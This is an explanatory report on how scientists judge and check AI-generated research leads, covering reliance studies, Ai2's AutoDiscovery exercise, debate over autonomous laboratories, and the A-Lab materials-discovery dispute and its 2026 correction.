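In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the visible reasoning and final answers of AI systems. In the 265 cases where they preferred the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with tools, they ranked its answer first 58% of the time. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented, they ranked its answer lower in all but one. Visible reasoning therefore gives doctors grounds for rejecting an answer. However, these rankings measure trust rather than correctness, and a wrong answer can come with persuasive reasoning.

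*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who reported more professional experience relied less on AI advice. According to the study, experience may protect people from bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice. The pathologists relied more on the AI when they felt more confident in their AI-assisted decisions, so an expert's confidence is poor evidence that they checked the advice independently.

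A research team can apply the before-and-after method to its own decisions. For each candidate, the expert records a probability before seeing the model's and a final one afterward, which takes about a minute. The team then compares both with the experimental result. After a year, the team will know whether its experts should follow the model more or less often, which it can't learn from studies of doctors or quiz players.

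### Students and AutoDiscovery

The closest example in the sources of researchers handling AI leads is a classroom exercise at the University of Washington. *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (September 2026), from the Seattle research institute Ai2, describes how students used AutoDiscovery, Ai2's agent for proposing and testing hypotheses on a dataset. The agent ranks results by "Bayesian surprise", placing them higher the further the data depart from its model's prediction. Twenty-five teams proposed projects, and ten projects went ahead for several weeks.

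A highly surprising result may be neither true nor valuable, since an error such as a mislabelled column can also produce one. The students had to work out whether each result was a discovery, a coincidence or a fault in the data. Ai2 describes four of their projects.

| Data | What AutoDiscovery found | What the students concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing lithium batteries | Routine diagnostic tests may themselves speed up wear | Only a correlation; needs a controlled experiment |
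| Six million polymer simulations | An exception to a decades-old rule about estimating atoms' charges | No published explanation; an open question |
| Light-sensitive proteins | Working designs attach the sensitive segment at a few strong points | Fits all their laboratory results and a known principle of binding |
| 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations | About half of the hypotheses were illogical | None worth pursuing |

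The reactor team blamed the simulated data, because AutoDiscovery evaluates surprise against real-world measurements. AutoDiscovery produced about 15 leads that might be worth following when it was run on measurements from real reactor experiments. The team's explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the polymer data were also simulated and gave one of the more interesting results.

The reactor students then did a small version of what this section recommends. They judged each lead for physical plausibility and logic, checked the strongest against the literature, and chose which ones deserved more work. Ai2 reports that using the tool required more of the researchers. This is Ai2's account of its own tool, covers four of the ten projects, and does not include a count of leads that later experiments confirmed. It is decent evidence that the output needs sorting, but weak evidence that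 the tool finds discoveries.

### Whether systems should act on their own results

Some people think the expert at each gate is becoming the obstacle. *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026) applies an argument by the computer scientist Richard Sutton to biology. Sutton wrote that AI advanced most when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and relied on computing power instead. Albergotti expects agents to run experiments in automated laboratories, analyse the results and order the next round. He expects drugs to come from industrial trial and error rather than elegant hypotheses.

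The case for autonomy is strongest where experiments are quick. A robot that finishes an experiment in four hours can run 180 in 30 days, but only 30 if it has to wait for a scientist's approval each morning. For a cell culture that takes a week, waiting up to a day for approval adds at most a seventh to the time. Google DeepMind's Natasha Latysheva describes a compromise in which scientists start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight, then adjust the direction of the work.

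Sutton's examples included chess and Go, where a computer can easily score every attempt. Bisht and colleagues accept claims of autonomy in mathematics for a similar reason, but reject them for natural science, where results are slow, partial and open to interpretation. They cite a 2025 study in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. If such an agent acted on its own results, it would keep spending money on a failed hypothesis.

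An editorial in Nature's *Volume 653 Number 8115* (2026) accepts that autonomous agents have greatly accelerated drug discovery, but says people are still indispensable for setting hypotheses, running experiments and catching invented claims. Bisht and colleagues require less human involvement, calling a system a useful "co-scientist" as long as people still do at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results.

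Real cases are hard to use as evidence for either side because it is often unclear how much of the work people did. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that a conference accepted three of four papers that an AI system called Carl produced with "varying levels of human input". *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 950 agents found the system mostly on their own, but the company's experts do not know what it does.

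Requiring a scientist to approve every step doesn't guarantee careful review either. Someone who must approve 180 experiments a month may approve them all without reading them, and the studies of reliance suggest that detailed explanations would make this more likely. It seems better to require approval only for the most important decisions. A team could let the system choose its own tests from an approved list, at up to £5,000 each and £50,000 in total, and require a scientist's decision before it exceeds the budget, uses a hazardous material, changes the acceptance criterion or makes a claim outside the laboratory. The team can loosen these limits if the system's predictions prove accurate.

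### How trainees learn to judge

All of these arrangements depend on having enough people who can tell when the system is wrong. According to Dolgin's feature, as relayed by Infobae, judging an AI-generated idea may take more knowledge than ever, just when students have fewer chances to gain that knowledge by doing the work. Pertl and Overholt could correct Co-Scientist because they already knew how the protein clusters behave. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, says in the same feature that AI-generated protocols are usually not very good and are more like recipes. A novice may not know which steps such a protocol leaves out.

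Google DeepMind acknowledges the risk that AI agents will de-skill new scientists before they develop the judgement needed to use these tools. It suggests periods of training without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Critics quoted by Undark fear that AI scientists will displace the next generation of researchers altogether.

So far this worry rests mostly on argument. In the pathology study, less experienced participants relied more on the AI, which fits the worry but does not show that using AI stops anyone from gaining experience. The Washington exercise even suggests that sorting an agent's output can be good practice. But its students had instructors to narrow their datasets and several weeks to think about each result, and a junior researcher with a weekly quota of AI leads may not have that help or time.

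A laboratory can test whether a trainee is learning to judge proposals by mixing ten with known faults, such as a misquoted paper or a missing control, into the ones the trainee reviews each month. It then counts how many of the ten the trainee catches before seeing any AI comments. If the number rises from four to eight over a year, the trainee is learning. A trainee who stays at four needs more time at the bench or with a supervisor, and should not yet approve proposals alone.

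## What went wrong when checks were weak or late

In November 2023, *Nature* published the first results of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who examined the data soon argued that none of the compounds was new, and in January 2026 the journal published a correction. Both sides published their analyses, so readers can see which checks were missing and what each would have caught.

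### What A-Lab claimed and which checks were missing

A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and measure the product, and its software decides what to try next. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71%. The targets came from the Materials Project, and calculations placed them all on or within 0.01 eV per atom of the convex hull.

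The evidence for each compound was an X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks at different angles. A neural network identified the compounds in each powder. Another program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one.

The most important missing check was a comparison with known materials. A good match between the target and the pattern is weak evidence if a mixture of known compounds matches the pattern equally well.

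The refinement program was also poorly tested for the job. In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues say they trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. They evaluated it on three mixtures of two other compounds, then used it on targets that together contained 33 elements. Its training rewarded it for reducing the gap between the calculated and measured patterns, not for ruling out other explanations.

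A third gap was in checking composition. X-ray patterns can look almost the same when one metal replaces another, so chemists normally also measure which elements a new material contains. The team did this for one failed target and found a phosphorus-to-metal ratio of 0.37, while the recipe implied 0.66. Measuring the successes the same way would have been at least as useful.

Finally, the search for earlier reports was too narrow. The team kept only targets missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals, and removed compositions found in a handbook and in a dataset drawn from about 24,000 publications. But the same material can appear under another formula. Halving every number in one target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, gives SnSbPb₂O₆.₅, which chemists reported in 1986 and which is in the ICSD. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same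 or a related composition for 38 of the 42 targets that it does not class as failures. A specialist could have found most of those reports in a few days, before the robots started.

### The four faults that chemists found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted his concerns on X soon after publication, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers 43 products, the original 41 plus two that people made by changing the heating procedure.

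In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the powder by weight. The table lists the faults that Leeman and colleagues found in the other 36. Many compounds had more than one fault.

| Fault | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆: several strong peaks have no explanation |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄: predicted as ordered, fitted as disordered |
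| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃: a known disordered compound fits the pattern |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆: reported in 1993 |

For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with four known substances: two related compounds, which made up 65% of the powder, and two unreacted starting materials. A single score for the quality of a fit can hide such a problem. An unexplained peak may worsen the score no more than slightly wrong peak shapes do, although only the unexplained peak suggests that the sample contains something else.

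The second and third faults both come from atomic disorder, which the Materials Project's ordered structures leave out. In the predicted Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions in a regular pattern, which should produce an extra diffraction peak near 21 degrees, but the measurements show no such peak. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.203 Å long, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide (4.214 Å) to nickel oxide (4.172 Å). That is the length expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, and chemists have studied such mixtures for decades.

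Szymanski and colleagues disclosed that they tried a disordered version of the target when the ordered one fitted badly. The objection is that this changes the predicted material after the measurement, usually to one that was already known.

X-ray diffraction sometimes cannot show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons, so ordered and disordered Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ give almost identical patterns. A chemist who thought the disordered form nine times as likely before the scan should still think so afterwards, however good the fit.

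For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that distinguishes order from disorder lies at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's scans began at 10. Simulating both patterns beforehand would have shown the team where to look.

Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab probably made three of the 58 predicted target compounds, or 5%. All three had appeared in the literature. The most convincing, CaFe₂P₂O₉, also occurs as a natural mineral, which mineralogists described in 2023 after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

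The critique also has limits. The critics reconstructed the X-ray data from published plots, which lowered its quality, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. They worked out full alternative fits for only some of the compounds. Their conclusion that no material was new also depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. The supplement gives no earlier report for four of the products: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. The critics consider the fits for the last three meaningless, and the expected pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known compound without calcium. If A-Lab did discover a new material, it is most likely among these four, and measuring their composition would be a good first check.

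### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he supplied more data to support the original identifications. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defence of publishing rough automated fits, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new.

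In the formal correction, published in January 2026 as *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because it had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets. They say that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and the word no longer appears in the paper's title. Reviewers assessed the new analysis before *Nature* published it.

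The table shows how much the answer depends on what one counts. The 36 confirmed compounds and the 36 in the critics' analysis are different sets.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | New compounds made | 41 of 58 |
| Correction | Targets confirmed, whether ordered or partly disordered | 36 of 57 |
| Correction | Inconclusive | 4 of 57 |
| Leeman and colleagues | Compounds probably made as predicted | 3 of 58 |
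| Leeman and colleagues | Compounds new to science | 0 of 58 |

In the re-analysis, the team checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks attributed to the target and, if one could, compared the fits. The original work lacked this comparison. In all 36 confirmed cases, the fit was satisfactory only when it included the target.

The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product has the right composition and basic structure, even when its atoms are partly disordered. Under that definition, a disordered compound that chemists have known since the 1980s can count as a success. The correction therefore supports the claim that A-Lab can make many of the compounds it is asked for, with a 63% success rate. It does not show that A-Lab discovers materials, and the paper no longer claims that it does.

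The two sides still disagree on whether a disordered product confirms an ordered prediction. Leeman and colleagues say it does not, because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Their argument is stronger if the aim is to find a material with the calculated properties, since the calculation was for the ordered form. If the aim is to test whether a robot can follow a sensible recipe, it is reasonable to count a disordered product as a success. The re-analysis relied on the original X-ray data, so any evidence it provides about composition is indirect.

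A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, and the correction appeared 782 days after the paper. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still have to verify and interpret the results. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not one of the critics, told Chemistry World that until software can allow for elements sharing positions, somebody knowledgeable has to work out what the laboratory made.

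### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME project made a much larger claim in 2023, predicting up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. Szymanski and colleagues chose A-Lab's targets from the Materials Project and used Google DeepMind's data to cross-check the targets' stability, so the A-Lab dispute does not directly test GNoME's predictions.

GNoME also lacked a check for disorder, which Leeman and colleagues say the GNoME paper does not mention. They noticed the same kind of problem in GNoME's list but looked at only a small part of it, so they could not estimate how common the problem is. The proportion of A-Lab's successes that lacked evidence of order, two-thirds, cannot be applied to GNoME either, because A-Lab's targets had gone through several further filters.

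Disorder could inflate a list of new materials. Suppose a known material has eight metal positions in a small repeating block, shared at random by four magnesium and four nickel atoms. The atoms can be assigned to the positions in 70 ways, many of them equivalent by symmetry, but several distinct ordered crystals may remain. A search could list each of these as a new material, even though a furnace might only ever produce the random mixture.

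Such entries may still be correct. Leeman and colleagues accept that another recipe might produce an ordered form, which would count as a different material. Until someone makes that form, the entry is an untested hypothesis about a known composition.

GNoME's developers have answered part of the criticism by saying that they took their copy of the ICSD in 2021, so their training data left out anything reported later. They regard it as a success that other researchers have since made some of the predicted materials, and Leeman and colleagues agree. These matches are good evidence that the list contains real compounds, but they do not give a hit rate, because nobody has counted the predictions that chemists tried and failed to make.

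A stability calculation does not show whether a crystal is useful, such as whether it conducts ions, absorbs light or costs too much to manufacture. A battery company would have to screen the list again for the properties it needs, and even then the crystal that forms may not be the one that was calculated.

Testing all 2.2 million entries on the list at A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days would take about 1,800 years. Crystallographers could instead examine 400 entries chosen at random to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of the full list are ordered versions of known compounds. The synthesis project by Prein and colleagues, which drew on GNoME and two other databases, does not provide such an estimate because the team picked the most promising candidates.

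### Three targets chosen on doubtful calculations

The A-Lab team also spent laboratory time on three of the failed targets because DFT calculations had predicted that they were stable. Szymanski and colleagues now think those calculations may have been wrong.

In the clearest example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a compound chemists have made many times. DFT placed LaMnO₃ 0.12 eV per atom above the convex hull, which would make it highly unstable. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ itself would lie above the hull. The team traced the problem with YbMoO₄ to a poor approximation of ytterbium's inner electrons, which made another well-known oxide seem less stable than it is. It suspects a similar fault for BaGdCrFeO₆.

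No one checked the calculated stability of each target's competitors against what chemists already knew. A simple program could have flagged any target whose main competitor was a common compound that was unstable according to DFT. Instead, the problem showed up in the experiments. A-Lab ran 11 of them on BaGdCrFeO₆ alone before stopping, which is about half a day's work at its average rate.

The team responded by recalculating its success rate without the three targets. Including the two compounds that needed human help, the rate rises from 38 of 57 (67%) to 38 of 54 (70%). This adjustment is slightly generous, because the team looked for faulty calculations among the failures. A target that A-Lab made despite a faulty calculation would have stayed in the count.

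It is also unclear how far errors in the calculations were responsible. The supplement cites earlier reports of YbMoO₄ and a 2004 report of a lanthanum manganese oxide, made at low temperature, with the same proportions as La₅Mn₅O₁₆. A different recipe might therefore have worked.

This is weak evidence about surrogates because any fault lay in DFT itself, although a surrogate trained on these energies would have the same fault. Learned surrogates have probably caused far more wrong decisions than have been made public. A company that drops a design after a bad prediction has little reason to publish what happened, and McGreivy and Hakim found that researchers in this field seldom report negative results.

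### How unchecked results spread

An error in one result can become an input to the next. This can be partly traced in A-Lab's case. The Materials Project described disordered materials as ordered. A-Lab took its targets from that database and used the same ordered structures to simulate the patterns it expected to see, so the prediction and the reference for judging it shared an error.

A-Lab's software recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and uses them to skip experiments whose outcome it can infer, which can cut the number of possible recipes for a target by up to 80%. Leeman and colleagues dispute the identified products of two of these reactions, KMn₃O₆ and Ba₂ZrSnO₆. If they are right, the software could skip a useful experiment because of a reaction that never happened. There is no evidence that this has occurred, but the risk is a good reason to store the confidence of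 each identification along with the reaction.

Corrections can also fail to reach every copy of a paper. In PubMed Central, a public archive, the A-Lab paper's abstract gives the corrected figure of 36 of 57, but a one-sentence summary just below it still says that the laboratory discovered 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. A person may notice the contradiction, but a program that collects text to train a language model may take in both figures.

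Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, argues that genetics faces this problem on a larger scale. Suppose an AI system wrongly links a genetic variant to a disease and someone deposits the claim in a public database. Other researchers cite the entry, other databases copy it, and developers train new models on all of this. The new models then appear to confirm the link, although every source goes back to one mistake. Greenbaum is particularly concerned about losing provenance, the record of where a claim came from and whether anyone tested it. He also warns that AI reviewers trained on the same literature as AI authors may approve the same errors.

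Greenbaum describes his article as a conceptual analysis rather than an empirical study. He explains how contamination could plausibly occur but does not measure how much has occurred.

The contamination trap in the NOVA model could make the problem worse. In this trap, false finds make up a larger share of the candidates that pass as good candidates become rarer. The invented example below applies this to a shared database. In each round, a system proposes 1,000 new candidates, and everything that passes a test goes into the database. The test passes 90% of working candidates. In the third column, it always passes 5% of duds. In the last column, developers retrain the test on the database after each round, and the share of duds it passes rises from 5% to 7% and then 10%.

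| Round | Working candidates among the 1,000 | False share of the database, same test | False share of the database, retrained test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 41% | 45% |
| 3 | 25 | 47% | 57% |

The third column follows from arithmetic once good candidates become rarer. The last column also assumes that contaminated data make the test worse by a specific amount. Nobody has shown either pattern in a real scientific database.

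If every candidate in the example had to pass a second, independent test with the original error rates before entering the database, only about 5% of the entries would be false after three rounds with the unchanged test. This would mean retesting 299 of the 3,000 candidates, and it would reject about 16 of the 158 working ones that had passed the first test.

Greenbaum's proposals focus on databases and journals, and include recording the origin of each entry and making it possible to withdraw a claim throughout the system, not only in the journal that published it. A laboratory could adopt a modest version by labelling each database entry as predicted, measured once or independently confirmed, and linking it to the original data. It could then find everything that depended on a corrected result, and exclude untested predictions from its training data.

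### Early signs and the checks that would have helped

Most of the warning signs in these cases were visible before publication, and many of the checks need no new experiment. The last two rows describe risks that have not yet led to a documented scientific error.

| Failure | Early sign | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A known disordered material counted as new | Several "different" products give the same X-ray pattern | Search by simplified formula, including disordered materials; fit ordered and disordered versions |
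| A mixture mistaken for the target | Strong peaks that the model does not explain | Fit known products and starting materials first; measure composition |
| A prediction changed to match the result | The structure in the fit differs from the one in the target list | Save the predicted structure before the experiment and report every change |
| Automated analysis used beyond its tested range | Training data from a single compound | Blind test on varied samples that specialists have already identified |
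| A target present in the training data | The target's formula appears in the training set | Compare the two lists before the first run |
| Laboratory time spent on a doubtful target | The calculation makes a common compound look unstable | Compare calculated stabilities of competing compounds with experience |
| A huge list of predictions with an unknown error rate | Many entries are variants of familiar materials | Specialist review of a random sample |
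| A doubtful result reused as fact | A database entry with no source or confidence level | Label its status and link it to the original data |
| An old claim that survives its correction | Two versions of a number in the same document | Search for copies and update them when the correction appears |
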